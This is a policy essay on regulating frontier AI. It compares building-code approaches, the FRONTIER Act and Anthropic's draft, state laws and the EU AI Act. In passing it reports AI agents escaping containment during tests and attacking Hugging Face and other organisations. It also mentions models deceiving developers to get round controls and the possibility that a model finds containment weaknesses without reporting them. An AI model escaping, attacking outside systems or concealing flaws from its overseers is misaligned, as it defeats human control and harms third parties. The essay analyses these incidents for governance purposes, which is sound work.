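A safety case also needs a sceptical reader. The cladding rule at Grenfell was performance-based, and officials relied on documents that originated with the manufacturers. In aviation, the FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees inspect and certify on its behalf. Landwehr says this arrangement seemed to work for decades, but the 737 MAX crashes cast doubt on it. The aircraft's anti-stall software met its specification, but a single faulty sensor could trigger it, a flaw the analysis should have caught. A reviewer who checks only whether a product meets its specification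 will miss a mistake in the specification.

### Landwehr's building code for software

Landwehr had already proposed a narrower kind of code in *We Need a Building Code For Building Code* (2015). He compared security staff to firefighters in a medieval town, always busy because builders kept putting up firetraps. His main example was Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that went unnoticed for more than two years. The programmers had not checked the limits of a block of memory, a mistake that software tools can often find and a suitable programming language can prevent.

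He wanted experts and software companies to agree on a code first, perhaps with insurers' backing, because he thought waiting for legislation was "wishful thinking". The code would require evidence that critical software was free of flaws that tools can detect. He also wanted to exclude any requirement that only "expert and intensive human review" could satisfy, since there would never be enough reviewers.

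By that standard, an AI safety code would have to leave out much of what people most want from it. Judging whether a model is hiding its intentions takes scarce experts a lot of time, and they may still disagree. Landwehr's code would suit the ordinary software around the model, including the programs that store it, control its access to other computers and record what it does. He did not expect even a good code to stop determined, well-funded attackers.

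An earlier attempt to rate software security shows how evaluation can fall behind new releases. The US Defense Department planned to favour secure products when it bought computers, and hoped this would persuade companies to improve their products' security. Its programme completed its first evaluations in 1984 and its last in 2000. It issued 85 certificates, about five a year, and left 29 evaluations unfinished. New releases needed new evaluations, and customers preferred recent products with more features to older ones with better-established security. Frontier AI developers release models every few months, so the same problem would be worse for them.

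Landwehr's idea led to codes for medical devices, power systems and connected household and city devices, all under the engineering association IEEE. CSIRO's *Building Code*, guidance from Australia's national science agency, extends the idea to AI and suggests that developers should have to comply to get approval or liability insurance, but it doesn't specify the minimum standards. It also describes the IEEE code for connected devices as guidelines in the form of questions, which an inspector could not easily enforce.

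### What an inspector could check now

Several useful rules don't require anyone to understand a model's goals. In its November account, OpenAI says that its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An inspector could check both claims by examining the network and timing a halt. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) asks governments to require that developers, users, and companies that run or offer models each secure the systems they control.

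Incident reporting is also easy to specify. Lehane wants developers to have to send prompt written notice when a model gets past another organisation's security without permission and reads, changes or destroys protected material. Aviation goes further and collects reports of near misses. Since 1976 pilots and others have been able to report them in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and receive some immunity in return. Landwehr attributes much of the system's success to NASA's separation from the regulator. A similar system for AI could help engineers learn from small failures. That would partly answer the objection that codes come only after disasters, provided the small failures resemble the large ones.

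Containment rules have a weakness that wind rules for buildings don't, because a more capable model may also be better at escaping, while a better house doesn't make the wind stronger. OpenAI's isolation measures failed against its own agents in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) also reported early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI now has its strongest models continually test the containment, which resembles testing a structure at the pressure it must withstand. The test is less convincing if a model could find a weakness and not report it.

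Fixed thresholds go out of date as well. The dollar threshold in SB 1047 would have excluded more models as training became cheaper, and a threshold in computing operations excludes more capable models as algorithms improve. If the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a model trained in 2027 with just under 10^26 operations would fall below a 10^26 limit set in 2024, although it would be as capable as a 2024 model that took eight times as much computing.

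OpenAI wants rules based on capability instead. In its *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each threshold before going further. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it.

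A code written in December 2026 could therefore cover some risks much better than others.

| Risk | Possible rule | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model | Minimum security where the developer stores it | Hire attackers to try to steal it |
| Escape during training or testing | Isolation from the internet and a working halt order | Inspect the network and time a halt |
| Hidden incidents | Written notice to anyone whose systems a model enters | Compare the notices with the developer's logs |
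| Everyday errors | A maximum error rate for a specified use | Test a large sample and check again after release |
| Help with biological weapons | Safeguards that block specified kinds of help | Have experts try to get round them, though others may succeed where they fail |
| Hidden goals in a highly capable model | Proof of safety before training or release | No accepted method |

The danger in the last row is the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear most, and better inspectors alone wouldn't fix it. Legislators could still limit what companies do without defining a safe model. Westover suggests temporarily forbidding companies to use AI models less than six months old for AI research, or capping the computing power they use for it. These are prescriptive rules, and an inspector with access to a company's records could check a model's date or the computing power used without knowing anything about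 the model's goals. The rules would give researchers time to develop better tests, but a model could still be unsafe after six months.

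## Whether a weak law blocks a stronger one

Legislators who can't yet write a rule about a model's hidden goals can still write rules about theft, containment and incident reports. Defenders of ordinary regulation expect a law with these rules to lead to a tougher one, while people who make the fig-leaf argument expect it to prevent one. Even if it makes a tougher law less likely, it may be worth passing if it does enough good in the meantime.

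### The break-even point

Let *S* be the benefit of a strong law and *W* the benefit of a weak one. Let *q0* be the chance of getting the strong law if legislators reject the weak one, and *q1* the chance if they pass it. If the strong law replaces the weak one when it comes, the weak law is worth passing when

*q1*·*S* + (1 − *q1*)·*W* > *q0*·*S*.

The arithmetic for a halt also applies to any stronger law. Suppose the strong law is worth 100, the weak one is worth 10, and the strong law has a 30% chance of passing if the weak one fails. Rejecting the weak law then has an expected benefit of 30.

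| Chance of the strong law after the weak one passes | Expected benefit of passing the weak law | Better than 30? |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 41.5 | Yes |
| 25% | 32.5 | Yes |
| 20% | 28 | No |

The weak law breaks even if the strong one's chance of passing falls to (30 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 22%. If the chance falls only from 30% to 25%, the weak law is still worth passing. An opponent therefore has to show that the weak law reduces the chance by nearly eight percentage points.

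The answer depends heavily on how much the weak law is worth. If it is worth 1, passing it makes sense only if doing so lowers the chance of a strong law by less than one percentage point. If it is worth 30, it is as good as the chance of a strong law, so passing it does no harm even if nothing stronger follows. Two people who agree completely about the politics can therefore disagree about a bill because only one of them thinks audits work.

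A weak law may also delay a strong one without preventing it. Suppose a strong law would do ten units of good a year and would pass in five years, while a weak law would do one unit a year starting now. If the weak law delayed the strong one by just under seven months, the loss would cancel the weak law's benefit. For someone who expects superintelligence within those years, delaying the strong law could be as bad as defeating it.

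Nobody can observe how likely a stronger law is both with and without the same weak law, because legislators either pass the weak law or don't. The evidence comes from experiments on public opinion, the history of other industries, and the wording of the laws.

### Promises that reduce the demand for law

The closest experiments concern voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies promise to do more than the law requires. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how voters, activists and government officials respond to them. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined.

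The most worrying result for campaigners is that modest promises influenced even activists, who follow the issue closely, and officials, who would have to write the next rule. Murray Edelman expected symbols to satisfy people who have little time for politics.

A Swiss experiment found much less. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 people of voting age in late 2019. One group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about voluntary measures by retailers to reduce plastic waste or by car importers to reduce emissions. A third read about the same measures, then read an article accusing the companies of greenwashing. Everyone then rated their agreement with various statements on a seven-point scale.

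Reading about the voluntary measures did not clearly reduce support for regulation. Support for making companies report on their progress fell by 0.22 points for retailers and 0.03 for car importers. Support for laws to cut the use of plastic products fell by 0.13, while support for laws to cut the use of petrol and diesel cars rose by 0.14. All of these changes could have been due to chance, but the experiment might have missed a small effect, because a change in either industry had to be about a quarter of a point to be distinguishable from chance.

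The greenwashing accusation reduced belief that the voluntary measures worked by 0.68 points compared with the neutral text, a substantial change. But support for regulation hardly moved. People who read the accusation as well as the description of the voluntary measures were 0.16 points more in favour of compulsory reporting than those who read only the description, and even that result was borderline. Exposing voluntary measures as greenwashing may therefore do little to produce a law, at least in the short run.

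The effects also differed by political view. People on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of government action after reading about the voluntary measures. The accusation did not raise their support above that of people who had read the neutral text. By contrast, the accusation made some people on the right more favourable to regulation. Kolcava didn't assign people to these groups at random, so the differences are only suggestive. If they also apply to AI, a modest measure would most reassure the people who had been asking for a strong one.

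Both experiments tested companies' promises, and a weak law could have a larger or smaller effect. A law usually binds every large company in an industry, which is close to the condition where Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect, and people may trust a law more than a promise. But a law, unlike a promise, can create an agency that finds problems and asks for more powers. Kolcava measured opinions minutes after people read a text, long before such an agency could have reported.

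Neither experiment was about AI. A comparable one on AI would tell a random half of its respondents about California's frontier AI law and ask all of them whether they wanted a stricter one. The Swiss results suggest that the effect may depend on how firm people's opinions already are. Almost nine in ten respondents had named plastic waste or car emissions among the country's three most important environmental issues, so many had probably made up their minds. American opinion on AI was less settled in 2023 than it is now, and a weak law might have satisfied more people then.

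### Why Philip Morris asked for a regulator

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro cigarettes, went to court in the 1990s to stop the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from regulating tobacco. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that power. Around the same time, Philip Morris began asking Congress to give the FDA that power.

In *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (2005), Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone used the company's internal documents to study why it sought regulation. Its reputation was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale, and it hoped that regulation would make it look responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. McDaniel and Malone warned that this could undermine campaigns to make the industry disreputable and give people the impression that cigarettes were becoming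 safer.

Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009, with support from both Philip Morris and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Rival cigarette companies called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because advertising limits favour a brand that is already well known. The Act also required FDA approval for new cigarettes but not for those on sale in February 2007. Philip Morris's support therefore fits both the fig-leaf argument and the claim that regulation protects the largest companies.

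However, the Act let the FDA set standards for what goes into a cigarette, banned fruit and sweet flavours, and stopped companies from describing cigarettes as "light" or "mild". But it exempted menthol, the most popular flavour, and did not let the FDA ban cigarettes altogether or require companies to remove all the nicotine.

The Act also preempted state rules on tobacco products themselves, including their ingredients, labels and manufacture. A state can't set its own limit on nicotine, for example. But states kept their power to tax tobacco, restrict its sale and ban smoking in public places, and they gained more control over when and where companies advertise cigarettes. People also kept their right to sue manufacturers.

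The FDA has used some of its powers. In 2015 it ordered R.J. Reynolds to stop selling four cigarette products, and it has rejected applications for millions of flavoured vaping products. But unapproved vapes became easy to buy. The agency took until 2022 to propose a ban on menthol cigarettes, and a new administration withdrew the proposal in January 2025. That month, more than fifteen years after the Act, the FDA proposed cutting nicotine to minimally addictive levels. The Act had also ordered large picture warnings on packets, but a court struck down the first version in 2012, and further lawsuits delayed the second.

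The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 21% in 2009 to about 11% in 2023. It would take better evidence to attribute most of that decline to the Act, because smoking had been falling since the 1960s, taxes had risen, and many people had switched to vaping.

The Act probably didn't block a much stronger federal law, since Congress had rejected a tougher bill in 1998 and was not close to banning cigarettes. States could still pass stronger laws on sales, because the Act preempted their rules about making cigarettes but not about selling them. Massachusetts banned the sale of menthol cigarettes in 2020, and California later did the same. If the Act had preempted both kinds of rules, those states would have had to wait for the FDA to ban menthol. For AI, the scope of a preemption clause may therefore matter more than whether a company asked for the law.

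### Two federal bills

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call, 2026). The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill based on that draft, followed in July. Anthropic was also showing a few congressional offices its own draft, which Politico published on 16 October.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft was much weaker than the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) and could prevent stronger regulation later. The main differences are between the Act's text and the draft as Hashim describes it.

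| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department, which must revoke it if they lose their independence | Can certify themselves |
| Power to block a model | Commerce can order a suspension at once | Commerce has to persuade a federal court |
| State laws | Preempts duties on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Preempts similar laws, and also stops states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
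| Updating the rules | Commerce sets minimum requirements and reviews them every year | Commerce can never set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in a few places. Hashim praises its rules on company security and how it handles containment failures and AI systems that do AI research. These are among the main concerns of people who fear superintelligence.

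Both bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. California's legislation uses the same figures and may be their source. Under either bill, Commerce could not use its emergency power against a smaller danger.

### Who judges the evaluators

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The FRONTIER Act has the same payment rule for its annual audits, which check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objects that the draft doesn't require evaluators to be licensed. He expects them to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits" at the lowest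 price, and Grenfell's certifiers had a similar reason to please their customers.

The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by putting the evaluator's licence at risk. Commerce has to revoke the licence if a model the evaluator approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. Evaluators must report at least every six months and examine models that a company uses only internally. But these rules apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, so they would not cover Safe Superintelligence, which has few sales.

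The evaluators' power is also limited. The bill fines developers who don't respond to recommendations, but not those who reject them, though Commerce could write rules that make some corrections compulsory. Precautions count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a developer that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a risk that many people would refuse. If an evaluator wrongly approves a model that then kills people, victims can sue the evaluator only for wilful misconduct.

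These weaknesses would give MIRI or ControlAI good reasons to call the FRONTIER Act a fig leaf too. The Act is still more useful than Anthropic's draft because it licenses evaluators, who could lose their licences for approving a dangerous model.

### Stopping a model first or arguing first

The two bills differ most in how they handle an emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary can suspend the development, release or internal use of a model after a preliminary decision that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer can ask for a hearing within ten days and is entitled to a decision within 30 days of asking. The first order lasts at most 45 days, and the Secretary can follow it with orders of up to 90 days, each supported by written findings. Disobeying an order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day,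 and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

Courts can hear constitutional challenges at any time, but they can't hear other challenges until the second, 90-day order is issued. A lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend that order, so the developer has to stop before its case is decided.

Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could continue until Commerce won its case. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

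Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved, since the government had ordered it in June to cut customers off from its newest models. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure to how the government handles urgent workplace dangers.

In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) answered that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the company. He also thinks the comparison understates the danger, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone.

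The FRONTIER Act deals with Anthropic's worry in other ways. The Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days, and couldn't repeat a first order without materially different facts. The Act would also be the only legal way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. So although the bill would give the government a new power, it would make an improvised order like the one in June unenforceable if officials gave that reason for it.

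### What preemption would remove

Supporters of preemption argue that conflicting state rules will slow innovation (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). When the Senate voted down a moratorium on state laws in July 2025, no federal safety law existed to replace them. The 2026 bills would at least provide one.

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but concluded that its "sweeping preemption" made it worse than nothing as written. He was making the break-even calculation without numbers, weighing the bill's benefits against the loss of state laws.

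The July bill preempts state law on fewer subjects but has no end date. A three-year limit would have made Congress revisit the issue or let the states resume regulating. Without one, the states have to wait until Congress acts.

Preemption also makes a weak federal law harder to justify, because the law would replace state laws that already do some good. Suppose those state laws are worth 10 and would stay in force until a strong law replaced them. With a 30% chance of a strong law worth 100, rejecting the federal bill would be worth 37, of which 30 comes from the possible strong law and 7 from the state laws. If the federal bill is also worth 10, passing it is worse than rejecting it if it reduces the chance of a strong law at all. If the bill is worth 20, passing it is worse only if that chance falls below about 21%. A preemptive bill has to be clearly better than the laws it removes,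 unless it makes a strong law more likely.

The FRONTIER Act probably passes part of that test. It would give the federal government emergency powers that state disclosure laws don't provide. It would also leave states free to protect children, regulate how people use AI and apply general laws that don't target AI developers. State attorneys general could receive developers' reports and sue to collect fines. The bill doesn't expressly stop a state from capping the computing power used in training, because a cap is not a disclosure, audit or reporting rule. A company might still argue in court that such a cap conflicts with the federal system.

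Anthropic's draft would give up more. Hashim says it was written to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make it harder for a court to block a frontier model than it is under existing law. If he was right, this part of the draft was worse than no new law, so it would have been a bad trade even if it had no effect on later laws.

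A bill's terms can also make it hard to improve. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators, so stronger rules on the preempted subjects would need another act of Congress. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, said that a law preempting state safety laws should at least create a system "that can evolve in time".

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Department update safety requirements, but officials may raise, not lower, the thresholds that decide which companies and models the bill covers. Although they must account for more efficient algorithms, they cannot lower the computing threshold in response. Congress would have to amend the law to cover dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

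### Anthropic's response

Anthropic first defended the draft. A spokesperson said it put into legal language the proposals the company had been promoting since June. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's position in June was that state rules should survive unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own proposal. How much that condition protects state rules depends on how rigorous the proposal is.

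Within days of the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite part of the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Cimino admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough". He said the new version would make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He was also open to changing the thresholds for catastrophic risk, but he defended going to court to block a model.

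Cimino also argued that a bill without preemption might not get enough votes, because some members of Congress are reluctant to pass an AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near the "very strong federal standard" that Anthropic had said would justify preemption. He also worried that lawmakers would treat the draft as a starting point for negotiations, even if Anthropic wanted more.

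By the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was asking for something quite different. His essay proposing a speed limit on self-improving AI said that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also said that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who had harshly criticised the October draft, agreed with him on both points.

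On 7 December Amodei said that he hadn't read the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that the preemption language was too broad. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that he still considered the company's position unchanged. This may be an honest account of a careless process, but lawmakers had been considering the text for weeks when Politico published it, and they had no reason to think the company's leader hadn't seen it.

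The episode offers some evidence against the idea that weak bills make campaigners complacent. Safety advocates attacked the draft within days, and Anthropic retreated. But the advocates had a stronger bill to compare it with, and the draft became public. If it had stayed private and Congress had adopted its wording, they would have had to object to a law already in force.

### One state after another

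The best evidence that weak laws lead to stronger ones comes from the states. After the veto of SB 1047, California passed the milder SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed with the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois with SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the Illinois law is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have yearly independent audits, which start in 2028.

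Three large states acted within ten months, and the last of them added a duty that California had left out. The FRONTIER Act then combined frameworks, incident reports and audits with licensed evaluators and emergency orders. Its drafters could borrow definitions that had already survived lobbying and a governor's review. This sequence is evidence against the idea that a single disclosure law uses up the political will for regulation.

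New York's case is less encouraging, because California's SB 53 gave Governor Kathy Hochul a respectable but weaker law to follow. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. The final law dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Without SB 53 as an example, though, she might have vetoed the bill.

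Compromises in an early law can also spread to later ones, since legislators who copy an existing definition avoid an argument about it. Both federal proposals reused California's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, although AI agents had attacked Hugging Face in the meantime. Mowshowitz thinks such incidents have shifted the balance of power and justify lower thresholds.

The order of the laws doesn't prove that each one caused the next. AI became more capable and more frightening between 2024 and 2026, which would have increased support for regulation anyway. The laws also came from different legislatures, and a Californian senator who feels that the job is done doesn't stop a senator in Illinois from starting. Better evidence would be California strengthening SB 53, as Congress strengthened its steamboat law after fourteen years.

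Preemption would interfere with this process. If Congress had overridden state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports after California passed SB 53, New York could not have added its version and Illinois could not have required audits. Unless the courts read it narrowly, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from strengthening the rules on those three subjects. It would rely on the Commerce Department to keep raising the standard. The tobacco law similarly relied on the FDA, but Massachusetts could still ban menthol sales while the agency hesitated.

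## What AI laws have made developers do so far

California, New York and Illinois passed their frontier AI laws within ten months, so a weak law does not always stop others from following. But these laws constrain developers only if they make companies do things they would not otherwise have done. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August, so there is almost a year of conduct to examine.

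| Law | In force | Main duties | Highest fine | Who can order a model off the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | No one |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, but report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | No one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Similar to New York, plus a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million | No one |
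| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

### The state laws

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three state laws, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's approach similarly. Companies design their own safety measures and disclose the evidence, because they know the most about their models, and officials then check what the companies say.

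The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is much more specific about what large frontier developers must disclose than about how anyone should check it. Each developer has to publish a framework describing its approach to ten matters, such as how it decides that a model could be catastrophic, protects unreleased models from theft and uses outside assessors. The law doesn't prescribe the approach, so a company that wrote "we consult outside assessors when we consider it useful" would arguably have complied on that point.

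When it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment of models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office reviews the incident reports it receives, but the Act gives it no power to enter a company's premises or run its own tests.

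A developer may not punish employees who work on serious safety risks for telling the state's attorney general about a catastrophic danger. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This protection may be the most useful part of the Act, because it doesn't rely on officials to discover anything themselves.

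California's Act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A developer has to report the theft of a frontier model, or the loss of control over one, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines by thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If a model deceives the developer to get round controls, the developer has to report it only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face killed no one and happened during an internal test, so OpenAI may have had no duty to tell California about it.

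New York's final law is very similar to California's, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes, but it gives developers less time to report an incident and also requires them to register with the state.

Illinois copied California's definition of an incident almost word for word. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. From January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's addresses, main owners and contact details, and the Act gives officials no safety grounds for rejecting it, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. A company that never files a statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

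All three laws let developers meet some duties by following an equivalent federal standard, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). California allows this only for incident reports. Illinois lets a federal standard replace the whole Act, but only if that standard requires outside audits about as demanding as its own. A federal rule without such audits would therefore not release a developer from the Illinois audit, unless Congress preempted the state law.

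The three state laws do not require developers to get government approval before training or releasing a model. The state can only sue afterwards, and only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the safety duties.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluation. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can restrict the model's sale or make the developer withdraw or recall it. The Commission doesn't approve models in advance, so a developer can release one before resolving any dispute about it.

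The Act states these duties in general terms, and a code of practice published in July 2025 fills in the details. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The code gives developers five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model, including cyberattacks and a model copying itself out of the company. Under California's law, these events count as incidents only if they lead to injury or catastrophe, or if the model deceived its developer.

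EU lawmakers have also weakened the AI Act before it fully applies. In 2026 they agreed to postpone its rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Supporters argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready. Lawmakers didn't postpone the rules for general-purpose models, so the delay mostly affected protections against everyday harms rather than catastrophic ones.

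### What developers published

Most large developers had safety frameworks before any law required them. METR had counted twelve companies with published policies by March 2025, six months before California's governor signed SB 53. The Act's own findings state that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. That a developer has a framework is therefore poor evidence that the law changed anything.

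The timing of publication is a better test, because companies had been careless about it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro and took several weeks to publish a safety report. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In July xAI released Grok 4 and published its safety document about six weeks later. Since January 2026, large developers releasing a frontier model in California have had to publish a safety document by the time of release. This constraint is real but small, because the company has to finish a document on time but doesn't have to change the model.

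SB 53 also produced new documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework that Anthropic published in December 2025, which covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Anthropic said it had already been following many of the practices under its own safety policy. The difference now is that the state can sue if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

Developers can still change their safety commitments. In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. *Time* reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this promise, partly because competitors were pressing ahead. SB 53 lets a developer change its safety framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

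A company can be fined under the Act if it promises a specific safeguard and fails to deliver it. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to breach, and their lawyers will probably advise them to do so. Minimum standards for the content of frameworks would remove much of this incentive, but none of the three states has set any.

### The first alleged violation

Developers' duty to follow their own frameworks led to a dispute within six weeks of the Act taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's framework required a model with that rating to have safeguards against acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work, and that the company had not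 put them in place.

OpenAI told *Fortune* it was confident it had complied. It considered the extra safeguards necessary only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, and it didn't think this one could. It accepted that its framework was ambiguously worded.

Since SB 53 took effect in 2026, the Midas Project has been able to accuse OpenAI of breaking the law, rather than just a promise, and ask California's attorney general to act. But OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether its own model met the condition. The attorney general doesn't appear to have fined OpenAI or anyone else under the Act.

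### Incidents and the European inquiry

Nobody outside the government can tell how many incidents developers have reported in California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish summaries starting in January 2027, with the companies' names removed. Some secrecy is justified because a detailed account of how a model escaped could help someone cause another escape. But if the summary records no incidents for 2026, readers won't know whether developers hid them or the law's definition of an incident excluded them. Ziosi and colleagues say California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

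The public learned about the summer's attacks because the companies disclosed them. OpenAI said in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for more information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the requests the first test of the Act's enforcement.

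Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on sale. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers questioned whether the Act covered the two attacks, because both happened during tests. But the Act also requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, and this requirement would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption doesn't cover testing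 in real-world conditions either, though nobody at OpenAI planned a test on Hugging Face. The Commission's case would be stronger if either company had put the model on the European market before the attack.

If the lawyers who favour a broad exemption are right, the law doesn't cover the period when a dangerous model may do the most damage. A developer could have an accident as bad as the one at Hugging Face and not be penalised, because it had not yet sold the model. If the Commission wins, companies will have to take as much care with tests as with releases, a much larger change than publishing a document on time.

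### What companies did without a legal order

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A month earlier it had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. No law in force required either pause. The September pause held up the company's most important work for 11 days, about 3% of the year.

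The law may still have had some influence. Seven weeks before the September pause, the Commission had gained the power to fine OpenAI, and a second serious accident would have been hard to explain to investigators. But OpenAI had other strong reasons to stop. It didn't know how well its containment worked, its customers relied on it to keep their data safe, and hundreds of employees at frontier AI companies had just asked for tools to slow AI down. Nobody outside the company can say how much each reason mattered.

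In October the White House and several leading developers also released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary path towards self-regulation. A company that signs the commitment and then ignores it breaks no law unless it also makes false statements about what it is doing.

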